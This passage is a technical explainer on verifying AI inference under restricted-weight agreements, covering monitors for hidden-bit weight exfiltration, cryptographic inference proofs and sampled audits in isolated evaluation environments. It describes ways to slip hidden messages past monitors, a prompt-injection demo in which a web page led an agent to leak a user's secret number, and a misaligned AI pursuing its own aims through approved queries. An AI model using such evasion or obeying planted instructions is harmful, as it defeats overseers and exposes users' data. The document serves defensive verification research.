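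An operator can also hide a secret message in an approved answer. Whenever two tokens are almost equally likely, the operator outputs one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1, and the text still reads naturally. This way, a thief could smuggle out the weights, or an operator could pass the answer to a forbidden query through a monitored network connection.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the shared seed to limit such messages. With the seed, only one token is correct at most positions, and rounding can produce a different one only where two totals nearly tie. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector limited an attacker to under 0.5% of the information it could otherwise send. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about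 one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10^-2 in one place and 10^-2 per cent in another, a hundredfold difference.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that false alarms become a problem when the verifier monitors responses over time. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one token that didn't match the rerun. When they applied the rule of Rinberg and colleagues to streams of 250 responses and raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, at least 98% of honest streams triggered the alarm. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so this alarm policy was partly Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' choice.

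Their own monitor keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. Suppose that 10% of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply its total by 2.8 after each response with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each one without. For an honest server, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If mismatches become more common, it does. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 200, which an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching, however long the monitoring lasts. After allowing for errors in measuring the honest rate, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the overall chance of a false alarm at no more than 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay like those used to measure that rate.

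The monitor caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in every simulated stream, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, but can hide data only in the closest ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The results for this second attacker are more relevant to restricted weights, because an operator that runs the serving software would normally know the seed. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught such an attacker at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token.

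If half of the example server's billion daily tokens are output, 0.030 bits per token comes to about 1.9 megabytes a day. At that rate, leaking the 200-gigabyte model would take nearly 300 years, but leaking ten kilobytes of forbidden text would take less than ten minutes. Longer monitoring might eventually catch the operator. Exact reruns would prevent this method, since every changed token would count as a mismatch.

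### Quantisation, expert routing and speculative decoding

Operators use several techniques to make large models cheaper to run, and each complicates re-execution. Quantisation is the simplest to handle if the operator declares it, because the verifier can rerun the same quantised file. The results can still depend on the kernel. Cankaya found that one quantised version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results with one kernel and different results on every run with another, so an agreement could require the first kernel. In *dynamic* quantisation, the server chooses the rounding scale as it runs. *Signed but Steerable* found that one such method changed results by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. To check outputs produced with that method, the verifier needs the whole batch, not only its size.

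A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can become a large one by sending a token to a different expert. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found mismatches in 1.65% and 1.75% of tokens for two mixture-of-experts models, compared with 0.40% and 0.55% for two ordinary models. They warn that four models are too few to show that the routing is the cause. Exact reruns may avoid the problem, since all but one of the mixture-of-experts models that Cankaya tested gave identical results under fixed conditions. The exception used atomic additions.

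In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or replaces them. This can double or triple the speed, so many operators will want to use it. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check for one version, in which the server records whether each token was an accepted guess, a replacement or an extra token from the large model. The verifier then reruns both models, so the operator has to commit to the draft model as well. They haven't tested this check, and other versions of speculative decoding would need different checks.

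Nobody has yet published a test showing that these methods catch a cheating operator on a frontier model. The largest model in the detection experiments by Karvonen, Rinberg, Ortega-Fernandez and their colleagues had 32 billion parameters, about a third as many as the example model uses for each token. DeepSeek reports that V4 gives repeatable results at frontier scale, which is encouraging, but this is the developer's own claim and does not cover the detection of cheating.

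## Proving an inference without running it again

A *verifiable-inference proof* lets a verifier check an inference without needing the restricted weights or repeating much of the work, both of which re-execution requires. The operator runs the model, then a second program that turns the steps of the computation into a proof, a file that may be many megabytes. The verifier checks this file on an ordinary computer, using the input, the output and a commitment to the weights.

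A valid proof establishes that the operator has weights W for which

commitment(W) = C and F(W, x, r) = y.

Here C is the commitment, x is the input, r is the random seed, y is the output, and F is an exact description of the model's arithmetic. This statement does not involve the operator's chips. Faulty or tampered chips may prevent the operator from producing a proof, but they can't make a false proof pass verification.

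### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix A holds the numbers for two tokens, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B holds some weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The operator claims that the product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier could redo the multiplication. Freivalds' test is faster for large grids. After the operator has committed to C, the verifier picks random numbers, say r = (3, 5), and multiplies both sides of the claim by them:

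B × r = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)

A × (B × r) = (45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)

C × r = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379).

The last two results agree, so the claim passes. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50, C × r would have ended in 384 and the claim would have failed.

For grids this small, the test takes 12 multiplications instead of eight, so it saves nothing. For grids with n rows and n columns, it takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³. At n = 5,120, a typical width for a model with 32 billion parameters, that is 79 million instead of 134 billion, or about 1,700 times fewer.

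Proof systems do this arithmetic in a *finite field*, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results that reach p wrap around to 0, like hours on a clock. A wrong product passes Freivalds' test with probability at most 1/p, and p is often two billion or more.

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to have all three grids, including the weights. A *sum-check* avoids this. Take the entry 50, which is 3×6 + 4×8. Draw one straight line through the two numbers from A and another through the two from B:

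a(t) = 3 + t and b(t) = 6 + 2t.

At t = 0 the lines give 3 and 6, and at t = 1 they give 4 and 8. The operator multiplies the lines together and sends the result,

g(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t².

The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. It then picks a random t, say 5, and asks for a(5) and b(5). The operator answers 8 and 16, whose product matches g(5) = 128. An operator that claimed 51 would have to send a different curve, such as 18 + 13t + 2t², which gives 133 at t = 5. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than two values of t, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/p.

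Longer sums take more rounds. Each round halves the number of products, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier has to confirm only two numbers, a(5) and b(5). It checks b(5) against the commitment to the weights. Because a(5) depends on the output of the network's previous layer, the operator proves it with another sum-check, and continues layer by layer back to the input, which the verifier knows. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes this procedure, called GKR after its inventors, for language models.

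### From one product to a whole model

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system whose proof covers every step from the prompt to the last token. The system first replaces the model with an integer version, because a proof needs exactly one right answer. It stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 and fixes every rounding step in advance.

The operator then commits to these weights by encoding them and building a Merkle tree over the result. Under this encoding, changing a single weight changes at least half of the symbols in that part of the encoded file, so opening a modest number of random positions is enough to catch a change.

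Because numbers wrap around at p, an operator could cheat by substituting one number for another. If p were 7, for example, 3 and 10 would count as the same number. Sable prevents this by keeping every total below p, which is about 2^31. Its longest sums of products stay under 2^29.

A network also has non-linear steps, such as the exponentials in *softmax*, which turns scores into proportions. These are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, so the designer puts the correct results in a public table and the operator proves that each value it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the operator used 2, 5 and 5. Then

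1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) = 1/(Z − 2) + 0/(Z − 3) + 2/(Z − 5)

for any Z. If the operator had used 4, the left side would include 1/(Z − 4), and nothing on the right could match it. The verifier therefore tests the equation at one random Z. The method fails if there are too many lookups, because p copies of the false value would add up to p/(Z − 4), which is zero in the field. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, so it splits them into groups of about a billion.

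These steps can take longer to prove than the matrix products. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving training steps, reports that softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with just over a billion parameters. The main matrix products took 4 to 6 seconds of the 41 to 59 seconds total.

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends the operator random numbers. In practice, the operator derives them from a hash of everything in the proof up to that point, so that anyone can check the finished file later. An operator could try many times to get numbers that let a false proof pass, so the chance of success per attempt must be tiny. Solberg puts it at 2^−103, which means that even after 2^60 attempts an operator would have about one chance in nine trillion of succeeding.

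### What the newest systems cost

zkLLM, published in 2024, could prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. Two systems released in November 2026 have brought the slowdown below a hundred.

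One is Sable, and the other is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a possible part of a toolkit for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

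The table's zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), its FlashProve figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and its Sable figures from Solberg.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B |
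| Hardware for proving | Not given | One NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds per inference | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Text covered | Not given | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Slowdown | Not given | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

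The two slowdowns are not directly comparable. FlashProve's is GPU time relative to the serving program vLLM, while Sable's is relative to Solberg's own program for running the integer model. Both use the time to read a finished text in one pass as the baseline. Writing the text takes longer, so the slowdown relative to a working chatbot would be smaller.

Some faster claims have less evidence. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the company Attestable claimed 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but by 12 August had released nothing outsiders could run and had not declared its proof system. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Without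 a GPU, proving is slow even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, took nearly nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

At FlashProve's slowdown, proving one query on the example server would take as much machine time as answering 72 to 94 queries. A server that only generated proofs could prove 11,000 to 14,000 queries a day. Proving all of the day's one million queries would take 72 to 94 servers, in addition to the one that answers them. Scaling FlashProve's measured speed to eight GPUs and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token gives a similar estimate of about 13,000 proofs a day per server.

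The verifier would also have to handle a million proofs a day. At 18.8 MB each, they come to nearly 19 terabytes, compared with about five gigabytes for the receipts and text. Checking them one per thread, at 21 seconds each, would keep about 240 processor threads busy around the clock. This would take roughly ten ordinary servers, which a regulator could afford.

Proving every inference would hardly be practical for a public chatbot, but a restricted model may receive far fewer queries. If an agreement allowed 10,000 queries a day, one additional server could prove them all.

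### Which model the proof covers

A proof about the integer model doesn't cover the original. In Solberg's tests, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Results were closer on benchmarks, where the integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

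Small differences are enough to prevent an honest operator from proving an ordinary answer. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from conventional inference matched the highest-ranked token of FlashProve's integer model at every position. This is unsurprising, because the integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at about 7% to 9% of positions. If each token had an independent 7% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in a thousand times.

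An operator that must supply proofs therefore has to serve the integer model. The agreement should name that model as the approved version, and must still require that the original weights, which are at least as dangerous, be locked up or destroyed.

The two systems also differ in how much of a reply they prove. FlashProve's default setting checks one token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but accepts some tokens that the model did not rank first. Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed between the two settings, so a verifier of restricted weights has little reason to accept the default. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the operator has cut short. Sable proves each token, the sampling and where the reply stopped.

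### Adherence needs another proof

A proof that F(W, x, r) = y shows that the output was computed correctly, but not that the query was permitted. If the restricted weights answered a request for a working cyberattack, a proof of that inference would still be valid.

If the verifier can read x, it can apply the rule itself and needs no further proof. If the operator wants to keep x secret, it must also prove that x passes the rule and show that this proof and the inference proof concern the same x. A shared commitment to x can link the two proofs.

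The computation needed for the second proof depends on the type of rule. For a fixed list, the operator proves that the hash of x is in a Merkle tree of approved inputs, which takes only a few dozen hashes. For inputs signed in advance, the operator proves that it holds a valid signature on x. Both take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a language model. A classifier is itself a neural network, so proving its output means proving another inference, and the classification may still be wrong.

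None of the systems above proves that an input passed a permitted-use rule. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) comes close with a check on outputs. It can prove that an answer follows a declared structure in JSON, a common data format, without revealing the hidden parts of the conversation. As with templates, text in a correctly structured field can still be harmful.

The verifier also needs the full sequence of input tokens, including any system prompt, because, as Solberg notes, a proof over a conversation with a hidden opening proves a different statement. Tool results enter the proof only as text, and the proof can't establish where that text came from.

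No such proof can show that every query was logged. An operator can hide a forbidden query by not making a proof for it, and the proofs for the other queries remain valid. A proof also doesn't record when or where the model ran. Song describes the claim as being about possession of a correct record of the computation, not about which GPU carried it out. An operator could therefore answer a query on an undeclared machine and make the proof a month later.

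### Proving less

The operator can save machine time by proving only a sample of queries. It commits to the whole day's log, and the verifier then picks random entries for it to prove. A thousand proofs would take as much machine time as 72,000 to 94,000 queries, or 7% to 9% of the example server's day. The operator can't know in advance which entries will be picked, so it has to record them all accurately or risk being asked to prove a false one.

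Another option is FlashProve-Next, which proves a random selection of the steps in each inference. Song, an independent researcher, designed it for models that run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The operator's normal serving software records intermediate results, and a separate program later proves that the selected steps are correct to within rounding error. This avoids the integer model but gives a much weaker guarantee. At the default setting, an operator can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the answer's tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

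Such a tolerance may suit commercial use, but for restricted weights, half of an answer is enough to contain forbidden text. Song explicitly excludes the case where a provider runs the full computation and then makes small changes to the output. The results are also self-reported and come from small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

A *dispute game*, such as Verde's method for settling a disagreement between two runs, requires almost no proving work when everyone agrees. If the parties disagree, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, keep the half that contains the first disagreement, and repeat until they isolate one operation for the referee to recompute. This takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million operations.

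The referee could also ask for a proof of the disputed operation, and then wouldn't need to see the numbers involved. But, as Solberg points out, a dispute game needs an honest party that holds the weights. If the model is dangerous to copy, that party would probably have to work in an isolated facility under the operator's supervision, and the proof would then lose its main advantage over re-execution.

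Spot checks take less computation, but they either require the verifier to have the weights or rest on weaker assumptions. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the operator commits to the model's intermediate states in about a tenth of a second, and the verifier recomputes a few entries using its own copy of the weights. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* doesn't need that copy. The operator reveals only the values along a path through the network, and checking them takes 12 milliseconds. The scheme's security rests on assumptions about how separable the values are rather than on cryptography, and nobody can be sure that those assumptions hold against a government that studies the scheme carefully.

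Finally, the operator could prove only the policy check and rely on receipts and re-execution to check the model's answer. Suppose the classifier has one billion parameters, a hundredth of what the example model uses per token. If proving it took 80 times as long as running it, the proof would take 0.8 times as long as answering the query, and the server could handle about 550,000 queries a day. This is probably optimistic, because small models take longer to prove relative to their size. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model about 100 times larger took only eight times as long to prove. The verifier would also need other evidence that the restricted weights received the same text that the classifier approved.

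### Less trust in chips, more exposure of the model

Proofs have their greatest advantage in the treaty case. A state that extracts the signing key from one of its own chips can forge attestations and receipts, but it can't use the key to forge a proof. The verifier also doesn't have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be subject to either side's government.

The verifier does have to trust the commitment. Solberg warns that the party running the model must never supply the commitment or the tables, since it could choose ones that suit it. Anyone can recompute them for a public model from the published weights, but for restricted weights, inspectors would have to supervise the operator as it computed them from a file the inspectors had reason to believe contained the right weights.

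The checking program must be correct too. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof but has no such guarantee. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone must compare them by hand. This is still less work than auditing a modern processor, and the party checking the logs can do it without the operator's cooperation.

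Sable's proofs put the operator's weights at risk because they are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all of them. A server that produced 11,000 proofs a day would reveal that much in less than two days. Solberg therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public, and it is unsuitable for restricted weights until it has a layer that hides them.

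FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. A company may regard these details as trade secrets, and a state may be unwilling to show them to a rival. Infobae adds that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of scope. Song aims to hide the architecture too, but has not yet finished that part.

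Sable's integer model is undefined if an intermediate number grows too large, and even an honest operator then can't produce a proof. Song observes that where such failures depend on hidden values, someone who sends enough queries can learn about those values by watching which queries fail. A dishonest operator could also falsely claim such a failure to avoid giving a proof. The verifier could check that claim by running the query itself if the model were public, but it can't do so with restricted weights. An agreement would therefore have to set a maximum failure rate or require that failed queries be sent for re-execution.

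Proofs don't replace the locked-down serving software either. The proving program has to read the decrypted weights, so the key broker must check its attestation and approve it like any other program. At FlashProve's slowdown, an operator that proved every query would have to load the weights on 72 to 94 proving servers for each server that answered users, and a flaw in the proving program could expose the weights on all those proving servers.

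## Inspecting sampled queries without handing over the log

Reruns and proofs can confirm that a model gave a recorded answer, but a person or a program still has to read the query to judge whether the rule allowed it. The operator may have good reasons not to hand over its log, which contains customers' secrets, its own research and, in the treaty case, perhaps military plans. A verifier can instead hold only hashes, pick some records at random and have them opened in an *evaluation environment*, an isolated facility from which only an agreed verdict leaves.

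### What a log of hashes gives away

Even if a log of receipts contains no text, an outsider can see from it how many queries the model answered and when, and can roughly estimate the length of the answers from the running times. Tsyrulnikov points out that a signing key acts as a lasting pseudonym, because anyone who sees the receipts can link all those signed with the same key. Receipts can also be linked by the measurements and the model's name. An intelligence service could learn from such a log that a rival's model was unusually busy on the night of a cyberattack.

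The operator can reduce these links by changing its signing key often, though each new key needs its own attestation. Tsyrulnikov also allows the software to write the same sequence number in every receipt. A verifier of restricted weights shouldn't accept that, because a gap in the numbers is one of the few signs that a record is missing.

Hashes hide long, unusual texts well, but someone can guess a short, predictable text and check its hash against the log. The hospital's template, for example, allowed 100,000 possible queries. A laptop can hash all of them in about a second, and a match would reveal which file the hospital was checking and for which flaw. A fixed list of 10,000 inputs is even easier to search. Logs are therefore easiest to guess under the rules that a verifier can check most exactly, such as templates and fixed lists.

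A commitment H(r, x) prevents such guessing if the secret value r has, say, 128 random bits and changes with every record. Tsyrulnikov suggests setting r to either the receipt's nonce or a random value that the issuer keeps. The nonce is a poor choice if outsiders can see the whole receipt, because they can read the nonce there.

The secret value r makes the log harder to check. A customer who kept a copy of its query needs r to confirm that the receipt matches it. The verifier can't compare the hashes with a fixed outside list, or see that the operator sent the same query a thousand times in the hope of a forbidden answer, because the same query now has a different hash each time. If the operator loses r, or claims to have lost it, nobody can ever check the record, so an agreement should treat a missing r like missing text.

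### Inside the evaluation environment

Cankaya's *System Overview* describes an audit for rival states. The design has not yet been built, and Cankaya published it in June 2026 partly to find out where other researchers disagree. The audit uses hashes from taps on the data centre's network cables. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, these taps supply raw evidence, and later checks determine compliance. The audit would work in much the same way with hashes from receipts.

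The environment takes up perhaps three server racks inside the operator's data centre. It holds three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This design instead requires each side to trust only its own computer.

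An audit has seven steps:

1. *Challenge.* The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them in over a one-way optical link. The sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser, and the operator watches the fibre for light going the wrong way.
2. *Surrender.* The operator supplies the text behind those hashes and the settings needed for a rerun. Glass splitters copy everything to all three computers.
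3. *Hash check.* Each computer hashes the text and compares the result with the commitment.
4. *Rerun.* Each computer runs the query again and compares the output with the record.
5. *Screening.* Each computer checks that the model was an approved one and that the rule allowed the query and the answer.
6. *Comparison.* The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. *Disclosure.* If they find no problem, they release only the hashes that the verifier challenged. Otherwise they can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

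The commitments prevent the operator from substituting a harmless query in the second step. The verifier can also examine any record later, as long as the operator still has to keep its text.

The operator worries most about the verifier's computer, which handles customers' text and the weights. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The computer might send a hidden message by varying the brightness or timing of its light, so the operator's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, then forwards it in batches or at random times. Because the verifier doesn't trust that equipment, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's machine, which checks that the operator hasn't altered it.

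The verifier's machine could also disagree with the others on purpose to block a disclosure. Each block would leak one bit to the verifier, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate. The leak would be larger if the environment released a separate verdict for each record. With 3,000 verdicts, the choice of which one to block could carry about 11.6 bits (log₂ 3,000). A single verdict for the whole sample would limit the leak to one bit, but an honest verifier would also learn less from it.

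Such a narrow output has some precedent. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analysed radiation readings from nuclear warheads and showed inspectors only "go" or "no-go". Harack and colleagues propose a larger facility, a data centre verified by both sides, and think such a scheme could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard than one in every data centre, but the operator would have to send its secrets to them. Under Cankaya's plan, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

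### Keeping the recorded answer from the rerun machine

Cankaya splits the job of rerunning queries between two devices so that the verifier can use commercial GPUs it doesn't fully trust. The *instructor* is simple enough for one party to build and inspect, and it holds the whole record. The *executor* is a fast machine that runs the model. It isn't given the claimed result, so a tampered executor can't simply repeat it. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the record.

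The test determines what the instructor must withhold. Suppose a record contains a prompt, a 500-token answer and a fingerprint of the model's activations. If the executor receives only the prompt, it must generate the answer one token at a time, which loses the three- to fivefold speedup from scoring a finished text. If the instructor withholds only the fingerprint, one pass is enough, but a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out an invented answer. The verifier also can't trust an executor that already has the answer to report which tokens the model would have chosen. A verifier worried about invented answers should use the slower, prompt-only test on at least part of the sample.

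Withholding the result also doesn't stop a dishonest operator and a tampered executor from both switching to a smaller model whenever a prompt contains a prearranged phrase, which would make their false answers match. The other two computers protect against this, because even one honest executor would produce a different answer, and the disagreement would start an investigation.

### Screening what the queries say

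An ordinary program can check whether a query is on a fixed list, has a valid signature or fits a template. These checks take so little computing that sampling may be unnecessary for them. The example server's text comes to about four gigabytes a day, and each of the three computers could probably test all of it within minutes. The operator would have to let the whole log into the environment, so a leak could expose more, but the verifier could then save its samples for the reruns.

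Checking free text takes judgement, so Cankaya proposes *inspector agents*, AI systems that read a record and return a verdict, and leaves the choice of criteria to the parties. One existing protocol, Agentic Witnessing, lets a language model read private files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each verdict carries at most two bits, so 3,000 verdicts carry up to 750 bytes. Nobody could steal a 200-gigabyte model that way in a reasonable time, but a 256-bit decryption key would fit into 128 verdicts. The environment should therefore combine the verdicts before it releases anything.

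The inspector also reads text that the operator may have written to deceive it. A query could contain a false note that a security team has already approved the work. If both parties must sign the screening program before it runs, the operator will have a copy and can search privately for wordings that pass. Classifiers that approve queries before a run have the same weakness, but an inspector can take minutes to check a record without keeping a user waiting. Cankaya adds that the verifier can recheck old records with newer software, so the operator has to guess what a future inspector will detect.

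Random sampling can also miss a forbidden task that the operator has split into harmless-looking queries. If the task took 20 queries and the verifier opened 0.3% of the log, its chance of drawing two or more of them would be about 1 in 600. Sampling whole conversations helps, but the operator could start a new conversation for each part. The verifier may do better to open everything that one account sent in a randomly chosen hour.

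### Recording what leaves

An audit reveals information about someone's queries, and that person may want to know what the verifier learned. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) presents CORDE, which gives users of AI services a record of what was disclosed about them. The user's data stays inside a TEE by default. Before the software sends any of it to the provider or a third party, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read.

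The log runs in a second TEE and numbers each user's records from 1. When a user requests their records, the log signs the latest number together with a fresh nonce from the user. The user then checks that no number is missing. Each copy of the AI software accepts only one log, identified by its public key, and the user checks the records against the same key. This prevents the provider from showing the user a second log with fewer records.

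In a demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the full request, including the number. A second agent investigated inside the TEE, identified the cause, and left the number out of its report to the provider.

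CORDE added only 0.44% to the average duration of 723 test tasks that made frequent calls to outside services. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received had a matching record. The log could add about 880 records a second, enough for roughly 75 of the example servers if each query needed one record.

A regulator could adopt the same idea for audits, letting a customer look up whether an inspector had opened its query and what verdict had left the environment. The design is less suitable for a treaty. Shiina and colleagues assume that the TEE hardware works and that its makers are honest, while Cankaya's design relies on neither assumption. CORDE also records disclosures without limiting their size, and recording a leak of a state's weights doesn't undo it. Even small permitted disclosures add up. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits the safety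 information that each review may release but not the total over many reviews.

### How many records to open

Take one day's log from the example server, with a million records, of which v break the rule. If the verifier opens n records at random, and n is a small part of the log, the chance of drawing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − v/1,000,000)^n.

With 1,000 violations, 3,000 samples give 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

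With only 10 violations, this formula calls for about 300,000 samples. That is slightly too many, because the formula allows the verifier to draw the same record twice. If it never does, and opens a fraction f of the log, each violation escapes with probability 1 − f and all ten escape with probability of about (1 − f)^10. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one,

(1 − f)^10 = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.259.

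The verifier must therefore open about 259,000 records. To have a 95% chance of finding a single violation, it must open 950,000.

At the example server's speed, rerunning 3,000 queries takes about four minutes and rerunning 259,000 takes more than six hours. All three computers have to do this work, so the larger audit needs almost as much computing as the original day's queries.

These figures assume that the screen recognises every violation it sees. If it catches only a share s, each violation escapes with probability 1 − s × f, and the verifier has to open more records:

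| Share of opened violations that the screen catches | Records to open if there are 1,000 violations | Records to open if there are 10 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 259,000 |
| 80% | 3,700 | 324,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 518,000 |
| 20% | 15,000 | Opening all 1,000,000 gives only an 89% chance |

The table also assumes that the screen misses violations independently. If the operator has found a wording that always passes, s is zero for those queries, and a larger sample won't help until the verifier gets a better screen.

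The required sample size depends on the share of records that break the rule and hardly at all on the size of the log. Cankaya considers this the main attraction of sampling. In his example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day, and about 11,000 checks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. Cankaya calculated this for cryptographic proofs, but it holds for any check that would expose a violation. Such a result is good evidence against large-scale misuse, but it is much less reassuring for restricted weights, since 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests.

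### Whether the risk of detection is enough

Sampling can work without catching every violation if it makes cheating a bad bet. Cankaya takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who described the covert adversary. If q is the chance of detection, L the penalty and G the gain from cheating, the operator is deterred when

q × L > G.

If the screen is perfect, a sample of 3,000 queries has a 95% chance of exposing an operator that needs 1,000 forbidden queries a day on the first day. A penalty slightly larger than the gain is then enough to deter the operator.

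If the log contains only one forbidden query, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of including it, so the penalty must be more than 333 times the gain, or more than 417 times if the screen catches 80% of violations. Opening 259,000 records reduces these multiples to about four and five. Repeated violations are also easier to detect. If an operator sent one forbidden query every day for a year, daily samples of 3,000 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

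A penalty of 333 times the gain is sometimes realistic. A hosting company that saves $10,000 by breaking its contract might well lose $3.3 million in business if its customer finds out. But it is hard to name a penalty 333 times as large as the value of a working biological weapon to a state that wants one, and the state would keep the answer even after it was caught. If a single forbidden query could cause the harm, random inspection is too weak to be the main safeguard, and the agreement has to rely on software that refuses the query and on control of the decryption key. Inspection can still reveal that the software is repeatedly letting forbidden queries through.

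The condition also assumes that detection leads to a penalty. If the operator can pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions, the penalty for a single query must be 667 times the gain. And it assumes that whoever cheats fears the penalty, which may not be true of an employee who plans to flee the country or a misaligned AI model that pursues its own aims through approved queries.

### Telling a fault from cheating

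Cankaya distinguishes three ways an audit can fail. If the operator can't produce the text, or the text doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the challenge. If a rerun gives a different output, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault. If the three computers disagree with one another, the evaluation environment may be at fault, and the disagreement has to be investigated before anyone blames the operator.

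Cankaya leaves the details of an investigation open because they are partly political, but wants a procedure that reveals more at each stage and ends by determining whether the cause was error or malice. The investigators might first repeat the rerun on the operator's exact type of GPU. If the mismatch remained, they could open other records from the same server and hour, since a faulty chip would probably have corrupted some of those too. They could then examine the server and, as a last resort, let a few cleared people from both sides read the text inside the environment.

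The parties also need to agree on a normal rate of faults. Suppose tests show that hardware faults spoil one rerun in 10,000. At 3,000 reruns a day, the verifier should expect about nine failures a month. If the agreement allowed 19, an honest operator would exceed the limit in only about one month in 900. But the ten spare failures would leave room for a dishonest operator to make about 3,300 false records a month, since the verifier opens only 0.3% of the log. Investigators should therefore look into every failure and use the limit to decide when to move to a more intrusive stage.

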